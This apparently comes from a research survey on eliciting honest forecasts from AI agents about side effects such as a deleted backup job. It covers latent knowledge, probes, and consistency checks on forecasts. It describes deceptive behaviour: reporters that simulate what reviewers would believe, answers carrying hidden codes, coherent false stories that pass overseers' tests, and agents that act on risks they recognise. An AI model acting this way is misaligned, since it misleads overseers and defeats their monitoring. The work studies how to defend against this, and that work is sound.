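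*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates reporting from answering more fully than confessions do. OpenAI's confession method updates the same weights that produce the answers, so training the confessions could in theory change or worsen the answers. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the main model works, so training the reporter cannot change the main model's actions. The developer has to retrain the adapter whenever the main model changes, for the same reason that prediction heads go out of date.

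### Reports after the act and forecasts before it

Barak and colleagues describe confessions as reporting misbehaviour after the fact, not preventing it. To stop the edit that removes job 14, an overseer needs the information before the agent makes the edit, but the judge then has less to check. Someone can check a confession about a finished answer by recounting its words, but there is no evidence yet about tomorrow's backup. The judge can only check whether the forecast fits what the agent has read, unless the developer runs the edit in a copy of the system and scores the forecast against the result.

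Some useful information does not require a forecast. "I removed job 14 without checking what it does" describes a past action, and a judge could verify it by searching the record for the job's script. That statement also gives a reviewer enough reason to hold the edit until someone has checked the job. OpenAI's format asks for uncertainties and judgement calls, and a developer could request the same report after the agent proposes an edit but before anyone applies it.

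Keeping the rewards separate is harder for a forecast than for a confession. A developer can score a finished answer without reading the confession that follows it, but a reviewer reads the forecast to decide whether to approve the edit. If approval is the agent's reward, an agent that frankly forecasts harm loses that reward, so the rewards are no longer separate. The developer could instead hide the forecast from whoever scores the edit in training, and let reviewers read forecasts only after training. The forecasts would then give the agent no reason to avoid harmful edits, so the score would have to reflect the harm in some other way.

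The developer could instead let the forecast affect approval but reward the forecast itself only for accuracy, as in the split between actor and forecaster. The agent then has no reason to misstate the risk, but it has a reason to avoid finding out what the risk is. Suppose that each edit removes a scheduled job, that one job in 100 is essential, and that the reviewer refuses any edit with a forecast risk above 5 per cent. An agent that opens every script forecasts correctly and loses approval for one edit in 100. An agent that opens none of them states a risk of 1 per cent for every edit, which is perfectly calibrated, and the reviewer approves them all. Opening a script is an action, so it is rewarded through approval, and training will slowly make it less frequent. The reviewer can counter this by checking the record of the run and refusing any edit that removes a job whose script the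 agent has not opened.

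## Forecasts about effects that no one can check

A reviewer can tell from the record of a run whether the agent opened a script, but not whether the company could restore its data after a disk failure six months later. Some effects come too late to train on. Others stay hidden, as when a backup job writes "completed" in its log but leaves a file that nobody can restore. Reviewers may also be unable to follow how an effect comes about. If the agent replaced the backups with a storage scheme of its own design, they would understand the question "could we get the data back?" but could not work out the answer.

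When no one can check an effect, a prediction head trained on observed events has no event to learn from, and no judge can tell a good forecast from a bad one. The developer can only train the agent on questions that someone can check and then trust its answers to the rest. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. The owner watches the diamond through a camera but does not know how to operate the vault's many machines, so an AI system operates them. One part of the system, a network called the predictor, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many sequences in the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted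 video people like best.

Some sequences of actions give a good video because they keep a thief out. Others give the same result by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict the video correctly after tampering, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation, so it has information that the owner needs and cannot see.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can label the right answers only in simple situations, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The developer trains the reporter on those situations and hopes it will also answer honestly about sophisticated plans.

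That training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator states what the predictor itself represents as true. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe, and states that. The argument that training cannot tell them apart has four premises:

1. People label only the cases in which they are confident about what happened.
2. In those cases, they are right.
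3. The network also represents the right answer in those cases, so the direct translator gives the same answers as the labels.
4. The human simulator reproduces the reasoning behind the labels, so it gives the same answers too.

Both reporters therefore have the same loss on every labelled case. Suppose the coding agent has such a reporter, and an engineer asks, "Will we be able to restore last night's data?"

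| Situation | What a reviewer would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test server: the job ran, and engineers restored the file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test server: the agent deleted the job, and the backup folder is empty | No | No | No |
| Real server: the log reads "completed", but the agent's edit has made the file unreadable | Yes | No | Yes |

The reporters agree on the two cases on the test server, which are the only ones with reliable labels, but they disagree on the real server, where the answer matters.

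If people label some cases wrongly, training favours the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose a misleading log fools the engineers in ten of 10,000 cases. The simulator matches all 10,000 labels, but the translator disagrees with those ten. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person is sure that another answer is clearly better, and rechecking the few labels that most influence the reporter. They regard labelling errors as the easier problem, because the simulator is a risk even with perfect labels.

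The conclusion is only that training might produce the human simulator, and the premises don't show that this is likely. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that the most natural way for the network to answer questions is to translate what it has already worked out.

### When the system that knows also acts

In the SmartVault, the predictor only predicts and a separate search chooses the actions, whereas the coding agent's network both chooses the edit and answers questions about it. Christiano and colleagues write in a note that the problem applies almost unchanged to agents trained by reinforcement learning without a predictor. They are right about the equal scores, because that part of the argument depends only on labels and answers. The pressure towards actions that look good is also much the same, whether it comes from a search over predicted videos or from training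 a policy on approval.

The premise that the network knows the answer is harder to defend for an agent than for a video predictor. A video predictor has to represent camera tampering, because tampering affects the video. A policy trained only on page speed may not represent backups, in which case no direct translator exists for questions about them. Christiano and colleagues count a fact's effect on the training loss as one sign that a network knows it. An agent built on a language model is more likely to know about backups, because the model has read about them.

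Labels are also harder to collect. The predictor can forecast the results of anybody's actions, so the developer can question it about a weak AI's clumsy plans. But the overseer of a coding agent wants forecasts about the agent's own edits, and reviewers understand a strong agent's edits least. If the developer trains the reporter on a weaker agent's edits, the reporter has to generalise both to harder questions and from that agent's edits to its own agent's choices.

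The agent's network may also do its own planning. Christiano and colleagues discuss models that have learned to search for ways to reduce their loss, and warn that a capable one could recognise which questions cannot appear in its training set and answer those differently. They had little idea how hard this case would be, and were unsure whether the problem they focused on, matching a model's concepts to human ones, made up 50 or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty.

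Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalized the problem by treating the system that answers questions as an agent. They draw the environment as a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody recorded whether the sun shone. Sunshine influences the measurements, so the AI may be able to infer it, but the developers cannot make the reward depend on it directly.

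They call an agent robustly capable if it would choose the best policy, as measured by its training reward, after any change to the environment. They prove that a training strategy that uses feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. An agent that gives the answers its evaluators would judge to be true can be as robustly capable as one that reports its beliefs, so a strategy that doesn't favour one capable agent over another may produce either.

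The theorem rules out only certainty, so a strategy could still produce honest agents most of the time. It also covers only strategies based on judging behaviour, so developers could still look inside the network. Most proposed solutions try one of these two approaches.

### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test proposals in a game between two players. One proposes a training strategy, and the other describes a possible world in which the strategy produces a dishonest reporter. One such world, however unusual, is enough to reject the strategy, because they want a method that works regardless of how a model reasons. A counterexample in this game is therefore weak evidence that a strategy would fail on current models.

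One proposal is to prefer simple reporters, because a direct translator only has to find where the network keeps each human concept, while a human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. This could fail if the network has a very large and unfamiliar model of the world. If it tracked a server as billions of electrical states, defining "usable backup" in those terms could take more parameters than copying an engineer's reasoning, which stays the same size however large the network becomes. Christiano and colleagues add that a reporter may be able to reuse the network's existing model of human behaviour. A language model has learned to predict what people write, so its reporter may need few extra parameters to simulate a human.

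A related proposal rewards the reporter for using only the early steps of the predictor's computation, on the assumption that the predictor computes that the diamond is gone before it computes what the camera will show. In the counterexample, a thief first makes the camera show a safe diamond forever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, it can predict with certainty what the owner will believe, but not whether the theft will happen. A reporter rewarded for using as little computation as possible can then answer "safe". The coding agent could create the same situation by making the backup monitor always display a green light.

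In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited other people to submit proposals. It received 197 and paid out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Several entrants noticed that a human simulator gives the same answer in any two worlds that look the same on camera, while a direct translator distinguishes between them. They proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state.

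The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed. It works out which worlds a person would consider possible given the evidence and how likely each one is, uses the seed to pick one, and answers as if that world were real. Its answers depend on the internal state, and each is plausible to a person, but they have nothing to do with what happened.

Suppose the agent makes 100 edits and the log looks clean after each one, but 20 of the edits have ruined a backup. An engineer who sees a clean log thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the backup is ruined. On average, the random reporter will warn about two of the 100 edits, including only 0.4 of the 20 that ruined a backup. It still agrees with nearly all the labels, because people label only the cases they are sure about, where almost every world they consider possible gives the same answer.

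Other entrants tried to exclude random answers, which may be hard to decode, by training a second AI to use the reporter's answers, for example to guess the predictor's internal state, and rewarding the reporter when the second AI did well. However, a reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. If the developer allowed only "yes" and "no", the reporter could hide a more elaborate code in answers that nobody can check, such as the Alignment Research Center's example of a question about what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The Center awarded prizes to proposals that only this yes-or-no code could defeat, because assuming that a reporter could compute it with little computation is a further pessimistic assumption.

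Other proposals improve the labels. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool other people, then label what really happened. Suppose there are 100 software weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only three others will miss it, so a reporter that simulates this observer would now match the labels less well than a direct translator. But a reporter that simulates an ideally thorough observer, who checks all 100, would match every label the operator can provide and still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

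A developer could also train a model on judgements of increasing quality and hope that it extrapolates to perfect ones. The Alignment Research Center objects that the model may extrapolate only to the judgements of a very careful but still fallible judge. If the developer labels each judgement with its quality, the model may learn only what the labelling process produces at each level, and its answer for a level that never occurred in training could be anything.

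*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes this approach with language models. It trains the model under oversight of varying quality, then asks it in deployment for answers suited to an ideal evaluator. The objection from 2022 applies, but it shows only that the extrapolation could fail. Testing whether it does fail in language models would require questions that the strongest evaluator used in training gets wrong.

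If they had to act with little preparation, Christiano and colleagues would train many different reporters and treat an action as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. In their examples, dishonest reporters err by reassuring people, so even a single warning should be taken seriously. But using more reporters also produces more false alarms. If ten reporters each independently flagged 2 per cent of harmless edits, together they would block about 18 per cent of harmless edits.

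### Reading answers from models that give false ones

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early experimental test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name "Bob" did. In the addition task, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high. They trained 96 such models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 kinds of question.

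The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. In the most demanding test, they trained a probe only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, then tested whether it could find the correct answers to the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt, where the model itself gives Bob's wrong answers. The best kind of probe reached an AUROC of 0.79. The two reference points were 0.53, from a probe that had learned Bob's answers, and 0.87, from a probe given correct labels and tested on Alice's hard questions. The best kind of probe closed about 75 per cent of the gap between them. The figure was 89 per cent when the questions did not also get harder.

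The best method closed between 40 and 92 per cent of the gap, depending on the dataset. This range excludes two datasets where the gap was too small to measure well. A method that closes half the gap may be useful to an overseer who has no other source, but it would miss many false statements.

The experiment also contains a small version of the choice between the two reporters. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to track either one. When the prompt changed to Bob, probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues' rule for choosing a layer uses only the training data, so an overseer could apply it without knowing when the model was wrong. However, they devised the rule after seeing which layers worked.

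They also tested a method that learns what the network's activity normally looks like on Alice's easy questions and flags unusual activity, without trying to find the correct answer. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. A reviewer could use these flags to decide which forecasts to investigate, although unusual activity can have harmless causes.

Later work studied models that withhold answers rather than give wrong ones. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it, then recovered the word by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they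 knew it. One family wrote replies that assumed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The most effective way to elicit the fact in all three cases was prefilling, in which the researchers write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue.

An overseer could prefill the coding agent's answer with "The main thing that this edit will break is". The agent would have to name something, even for a harmless edit. To interpret the answer, the overseer would need to know what the agent says about edits that break nothing.

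*MechELK* (2026) describes a method that locates the parts of a network that carry a fact, tests whether they affect its answers, and then amplifies them. It reports that the method identified the knowledge in 78.3 per cent of cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive. To do the same for a side effect, someone would first have to establish that the agent knew about it.

Other researchers train a second model to describe a network's activity in words. *Split Personality Training* contrasts two such decoders, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, with its own reporter, which works inside the model and can use its internal states directly. Like the reporter in the vault, a decoder needs training examples with known answers, so it could also learn to give the answer a person would expect.

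### Constructed liars and ordinary training

Researchers deliberately made the quirky and secretive models dishonest, so they know exactly what those models know. But Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) warn in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that an implanted behaviour may occupy a small part of the network and so be easy to find. They instead studied models from Chinese developers, whose ordinary training teaches them to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts, such as the events of 1989 in Tiananmen Square. The models sometimes answer correctly, which is evidence that they know the facts.

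The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 topics and kept the 100 that the model Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They adjusted their techniques on ten of these, tested them on the other 90, and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model. Three techniques were the most reliable at making the models more truthful. One gave the model plain text to continue, without the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant. The text introduced a censored AI and its answer, and then an unbiased AI whose answer the model had to write. Another put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt. In the third, the researchers trained the model on examples of honesty unrelated to the sensitive topics.

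The strongest techniques also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none removed all the false answers. On one smaller model, prefilling also increased the number of false claims.

Casademunt and colleagues also found that a censored model, when asked, could judge whether its own response was false almost as well as an uncensored model could. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were an alternative that took less compute. An overseer can easily try asking the agent, in a new session, whether its earlier forecast was true.

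Censored models resemble an agent whose training rewarded reassuring forecasts more closely than models trained to lie about Bob's sums do. Their developers were not building a test for lie detectors, and their false answers are varied and fluent. But developers trained these models to avoid a known list of topics, while training on reviewers' approval can distort a forecast about anything they dislike. A censored model also read about the Tiananmen protests in many texts before anyone censored it, whereas no text states what will happen to this company's backups when the agent removes job 14. The agent has to work that out from the files, and training that never rewarded the answer may have taught it not to. In that case no probe can find the answer, because the agent never worked it out.

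Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over questions they always refused. The occasional truthful answers make it reasonable to conclude that the models had the knowledge. However, the results do not cover knowledge that a model never reveals, and if an agent has never mentioned a side effect, its overseer has no such evidence that the agent knows about it.

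### Whether honesty carries over

Christiano and colleagues describe a common view among people who expect alignment to work out in practice, which is that a model trained to answer honestly where people can check will also answer honestly where they can't. Honest answering could be one habit that applies to every question, while a human simulator has to keep track of what each reviewer would notice. Christiano gave about even odds that somebody could solve the problem in the worst case, and a method that only has to work in practice has an easier target.

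Several findings support the reply. Mallen and colleagues found that probes trained on easy questions still worked on hard ones, and worked better when the base model was more capable. Casademunt and colleagues made models more truthful about censored history by training them on honesty in other areas. If truthfulness were separate for each topic, that training should have had little effect on the models' answers about censored history.

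But the models did not become fully honest. In other work, Anthropic trained models to predict whether they would know an answer, and they were less well calibrated on new kinds of task. The hard questions in Mallen and colleagues' study were harder versions of the easy ones, such as sums with larger numbers. Going from "will the tests pass?" to "will the data survive a disk failure?" is a bigger change, because the reviewer's evidence changes as well as the difficulty.

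Developers can test the reply directly on effects that are merely late, because they can eventually check the answer. They could train a coding agent only on effects that appear within a day, then ask it about effects that take a week, a month or six months. A test server makes this quicker, since engineers can set its clock forward, run months of scheduled jobs in an afternoon and then disconnect a disk. The agent could also read a company's record of an edit from two years ago, up to the moment of approval, and forecast the effects, which the company now knows. However, these would be other people's edits rather than the agent's own.

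The test has to distinguish an agent that honestly reports its own predictions from a human simulator, which reports what the reviewers would predict. A simple accuracy score can favour the simulator. Suppose the test has 200 delayed effects, and reviewers who see only the evidence available at approval predict 160 of them correctly. The simulator would also get 160 right, or 80 per cent, while an honest agent with imperfect knowledge might get only 150 right, or 75 per cent. The two differ more clearly on the 40 effects that the reviewers got wrong. The simulator gets none of these right, while the honest agent gets about 30 if its errors are spread evenly.

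Hidden effects permit a similar test if someone pays for a proper inspection, such as restoring a random sample of backups on a spare machine. If the developer uses those inspections as training labels, training will favor predicting what the inspector would report over predicting what a hurried reviewer would report, and those predictions will be wrong wherever the inspection is wrong. Some inspections therefore have to be kept out of training. When no person can follow how an effect comes about, there may be no inspection to hold back, and an overseer would have to extrapolate from how well the agent predicted delayed and hidden effects.

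## Testing forecasts against plans, values and each other

When nobody can inspect the long-run effect of an agent's action, an overseer can still check whether the agent's forecast fits its plan, the reward it expects, its other forecasts and the early results.

### Plans that don't fit the forecast

An overseer can compare a forecast with a plan by asking whether the plan's steps would make sense if the forecast were true. Suppose the coding agent has to migrate a database and forecasts a 0.1 per cent chance that anyone will need to undo the migration. Its plan starts with a full copy of the database, which takes 20 minutes. Without a copy, undoing the migration would take ten hours. Making the copy therefore saves time on average only if the chance of having to undo the migration is above 20/600, or 3.3 per cent. The agent is preparing for a risk at least 33 times the one it stated, unless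 it always makes a copy out of habit. A reviewer can check for habit by looking at what the agent did before migrations that really were safe.

Comparing an agent's forecast with its plan catches agents that take precautions against a danger they deny. An agent that doesn't know about a side effect will pass, because it has nothing to prepare for. An agent that expects the backups to stop but doesn't care about losing them will also pass.

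A declared plan is also a poor guide to what an agent will do. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote plans and then worked through the tasks with the plans in view. A program checked whether each run contained every declared step in order, allowing other actions in between. On the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, only 12 to 25 per cent of runs passed, depending on the model. The highest pass rate on any set of tasks was 68 per cent, for one model on web browsing. Runs with longer plans passed less often. On the software tasks, Gemma-4-26B followed 33 per cent of its shortest plans and 4 per cent of those with six or seven steps. The check is strict, since an agent with a 90 per cent chance of carrying out each step would complete only 59 per cent of five-step plans.

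Agents sometimes have good reason to depart from a plan. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs in which most of the coding agents had instructions to find a fault, reproduce it, patch the code and test the patch. GPT-5 mini often skipped the second step on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success rates for all four models, so some agents had probably lost track of it. Although these agents did not write their own plans, the results suggest that departures are too common to be a sign of concealment, and that an overseer should ask for a new forecast when the plan changes.

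### Agents that name a risk and take it anyway

The overseer can also compare the forecast with what the agent does. For *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), Tang, Li and colleagues took 328 recorded runs in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting files from a full disk without checking whether they mattered. They presented each situation in three forms to nine models.

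| What the model had to do | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Recognise the risk from a short, general description | above 98% |
| Recognise the risk in the record of the run | 78.2% |
| Continue the run safely from just before the risky action | 13.3% |

Every case came from a run that had already gone wrong, so the last figure exaggerates how often agents act dangerously in ordinary work. A model that answered "risky" to everything would also have scored 100 per cent on the first two tests. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, but the gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it was about as large in the more capable ones. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes a similar split in moral judgement, where models call an action wrong as observers and then take it as agents.

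Most of the models in Tang and colleagues' study seem to have had the relevant knowledge but not used it. When a second session of the same model reviewed each proposed action, given a general description of the situation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate rose from 18.3 to 79.6 per cent. Telling the agent to be careful raised it to only 55.2 per cent. Asking an agent for a forecast before it acts may therefore prevent some harm, even if the agent would otherwise have ignored what it knew.

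Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed a statistical test that compares an agent's statements with its actions and makes no assumption about what the agent wants. If a stated probability contains everything the agent knows about an outcome, then, given that probability, its choice of action should not help anyone predict the outcome. Suppose the coding agent states a 1 per cent risk for each of 500 edits but makes a safety copy before only 100 of them. If those 100 fail more often than the rest, the agent's actions reflect something about the risk that its forecasts left out.

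Yamin and colleagues asked four models for the probability of a disease in one session and for a diagnosis in another. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the diagnosis contained information that the stated probability did not. Using both to make predictions, instead of the stated probability alone, reduced the average squared error by about 5 to 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model. The test requires known outcomes, so an overseer could run it only on past cases.

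More capable models contradict themselves less. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for probabilities, decisions and bets on the same 500 cases in each of three fields, using 16 prompts. For the most capable models, a single inferred degree of belief predicted most of the answers, including answers to kinds of question that the researchers had not used to fit their method. The models' stated probabilities were also fairly good measures of that belief. The questions were about patients, games and social science experiments, not the effects of the models' own actions.

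### Rewards that the forecast does not explain

The overseer can add up the reward expected from the effects the agent describes and compare the sum with the agent's value estimate, the total reward it expects. Suppose the coding agent's value estimate for an edit is 9 points, and the only rewarded effect it describes is an 80 per cent chance of meeting a speed target worth 5 points. That effect accounts for 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, which leaves 5 unexplained.

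The agent might expect an effect it has not described. For example, the edit could make the speed test load a stored copy of the page, so all later speed tasks in the session would pass too. But there are ordinary explanations too. The value estimate includes reward from later tasks unrelated to the edit. An agent that picks the best-rated of many edits also tends to overrate the one it picks, and its description may have left out a harmless benefit.

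The overseer can narrow this down by checking the value estimate for leaving the site alone. If that estimate is 5, the agent expects those points without the edit, and the edit adds the 4 that its description explains. If the estimate is 1, the edit adds 8 points, of which 4 are still unexplained. The overseer could then remove one line of the edit at a time and see how the estimate changes. If removing the line that stores pages lowers the estimate by 4, the reviewer should read that line.

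An edit that stops the backups can pass this test if the agent's reward does not depend on them, because leaving them out of the forecast then creates no gap. An omitted gain and an omitted loss of the same size also leave no gap, because they cancel out. The test is useless if the description comes from a belief map, which matches the agent's values by construction.

There is little evidence on how well the comparison works in practice, partly because a language-model agent in ordinary use gives out no value estimate. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, came closest by inferring values from the choices of gpt-oss-20b, a small model that had to collect a key and reach a goal in a grid. They estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and defined the belief-action gap as

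value of the best action given those beliefs − value of the action taken.

The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. However, part of the gap may come from errors in the inferred values, which predicted only 45.2 per cent of unseen choices after reasoning, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four moves. In three of the failures described, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. An overseer who had asked only for the forecast would have known about the wall but misjudged what the model would do.

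### Forecasts that contradict each other

Probabilities about related events have to fit together. Suppose the coding agent puts the chance of losing data this year at 1 per cent. In separate sessions, the overseer asks three more questions. The agent gives a 5 per cent chance that the disk will fail, a 90 per cent chance of losing data if it does, and a 0.1 per cent chance if it doesn't. These answers imply an overall chance of

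0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.046,

or 4.6 per cent. At least one of the four answers is wrong, and the overseer has found this out without waiting for a disk to fail.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested ten rules of this kind on questions about news events. It measured each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives a 70 per cent chance that a restored backup will work and a 50 per cent chance that it won't, a trader can sell it a $1 bet on each outcome for a total of $1.20 and pay out exactly $1. Allowing for a small amount of noise, OpenAI's o1-mini broke the rule that the probabilities of opposite events must add up to 100 per cent in more than half of the cases.

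Models with fewer contradictions generally forecast better. The best indicator was violations of the rule that the probability of two events together equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. On one set of questions, these violations had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error. For violations of the simple rule about opposite events, the correlation was 0.60 on the same questions and −0.36 on another set. The sample of models was small, and some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

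The conditional rule is also harder to satisfy by accident. A forecaster that answers "50 per cent" to every question passes seven of the ten checks, including those on opposites and rephrased questions, but fails the conditional rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

Newer models pass most simple checks. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short records, such as a fault-inspection log, and compared their overall probabilities with the ones implied by their separate answers, as in the disk example. The two differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger contradictions on some questions, and these persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

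Rewording the questions shows whether a gap changes with the wording or persists. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly changed direction from one wording to the next, so averaging several answers would remove much of the error. Gemini's persisted, so asking again would not help. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, partly because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. The gap does not show which answer is wrong. For Gemini it was more often the direct answer, and for Haiku the one worked out from the parts. This was a small study by one researcher, and the models did not choose any actions.

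Separate copies of the model can also check each other, but agreement between them is weak evidence. In the SWE-bench Pro study, even different models agreed on most coding tasks, and they were usually wrong when they did. Forecasts can also agree while omitting an effect that no copy knows about. Disagreement is more useful. If the acting agent opened the script behind job 14 and forecasts no risk, but a copy that has read the same script warns about backups, the reviewer should find out why.

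### Early results and the agent's record

A forecast about a distant effect usually implies something about the next few hours. If an agent predicts that the company will be able to restore its data six months from now, a new backup file should exist tomorrow morning and open on a spare machine. The overseer can require these intermediate forecasts before the edit goes in and check them as soon as possible. This catches agents that misunderstand the system and lets the overseer stop an edit before the harm grows, but it misses effects that leave no early sign.

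The record also helps the overseer decide how far to trust forecasts that nobody can check yet. Suppose the overseer thinks the agent could be one of three kinds. The first is careful and honest, and 95 per cent of its early forecasts are right. The second is careless and gets 70 per cent right. The third is as careful as the first about anything that people will check soon, but gives reassuring forecasts about everything else. The overseer sees ten correct early forecasts in a row.

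| Kind of agent | Probability before | Probability after ten correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 75% | 93% |
| Careless | 20% | 1% |
| Honest only about what people will check | 5% | 6% |

The record almost rules out carelessness, but it can't distinguish the two careful agents, however long it gets. A good record also supports only later forecasts of a similar kind. If the agent has predicted page speeds well for a year, the overseer has learned little about its forecasts of backups. A bad record applies more readily to other kinds of forecast. If effects that the agent gave a 5 per cent chance of happening within a day have happened 15 per cent of the time, an overseer has no reason to trust its 5 per cent forecasts about next year.

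### Warnings about everything

If an overseer penalised the agent for every early effect it failed to forecast, the agent could avoid all penalties by warning that each edit may affect backups, security, billing, logs and anything else it can think of. Reviewers would soon stop reading the warnings.

To prevent this, the overseer has to score how much a forecast adds to what reviewers already know. The base rate is a natural starting point. Suppose 20 of 1,000 edits stop the backups. The table compares three agents by their Brier penalty, which is (c − Y)² for each forecast. The third agent gives 25 edits a 60 per cent chance of stopping the backups, and 15 of them do. It gives the rest a 0.5 per cent chance.

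| Forecasts | Effects without a warning | False warnings | Total Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for every edit | 0 | 980 | 980 |
| 2% for every edit | 20 | 0 | 19.6 |
| 60% for 25 edits, 0.5% for the rest | 5 | 10 | 11.0 |

An overseer who counted only missed effects would prefer the first agent, whose warnings are useless. That agent's Brier penalty is far higher than that of an agent that always states the base rate, while the selective agent's is 44 per cent lower. This percentage reduction is a reasonable measure of how informative a forecast is. The overseer can compute it only for effects that appear, and should use it to reward only the forecast, not the choice of action, because otherwise the agent can again gain by choosing actions whose effects are easy to predict.

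Probabilities also keep the agent from relying on vague words like "may". A forecast that never varies can't distinguish one case from another, even if it sounds definite. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models promised strong compliance with their instructions in every run. Under pressure, they then broke the instructions in 2.9 to 6.2 per cent of runs, and the promises gave no indication of which runs these would be.

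### A coherent false story

All four comparisons look for contradictions, so an agent with a consistent false story can pass them. The coding agent might claim that job 14 is an outdated duplicate and that the hosting company makes the real backups. It plans no precautions, which fits that claim. Its reward comes from page speed, which its forecast describes correctly. When the reviewer asks about disk failures in different words, the agent gives a low risk of data loss each time, and its conditional probabilities agree. Pages load faster the next day, as it predicted. Checking whether a new backup file exists would expose the false story, unless the edit leaves an old job writing files that nobody can restore.

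A human simulator can pass consistency tests even more easily, because it reports what a reviewer would believe, and a sensible reviewer's beliefs are consistent. The random reporter in the Alignment Research Center's prize contest can also pass easily, as long as it keeps to one imagined world. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their own test would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated enough agent.

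Coherence also does not lead a model to learn the truth when the falsehoods are coherent too. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports experiments on small models. The largest model gave 59 per cent of its probability to the correct answer when the errors in the training data were random, but models of every size tested showed no preference for the truth when all the errors followed one consistent false rule.

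One reply is that a false story is hard to keep up across separate sessions. If the agent invented the hosting company's backups during its run, a copy that has not read the story is unlikely to invent the same thing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment that gives some support to this view. Deceptive answers from GPT-5 fooled a very small model when it judged them directly, but honest answers ranked higher when scored by how well answers to different questions supported each other. The reply fails when the false story is an obvious one, such as "removing an old scheduled job is harmless", because every copy may say it unprompted.

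### Keeping the tests out of training

A developer who finds contradictions will want to train them away, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites several studies that found training can do this. But an agent can stop contradicting itself either by becoming more accurate or by making its errors consistent with each other.

Paleka and colleagues saw a mild version of the problem in a forecaster that asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted the answers to fit a chosen consistency rule. Its forecasts became more consistent on that rule, but did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate. Because the researchers adjusted the answers without training the model, this is only indirect evidence about training. They warn that a model trained on consistency could learn to score well on consistency without forecasting better.

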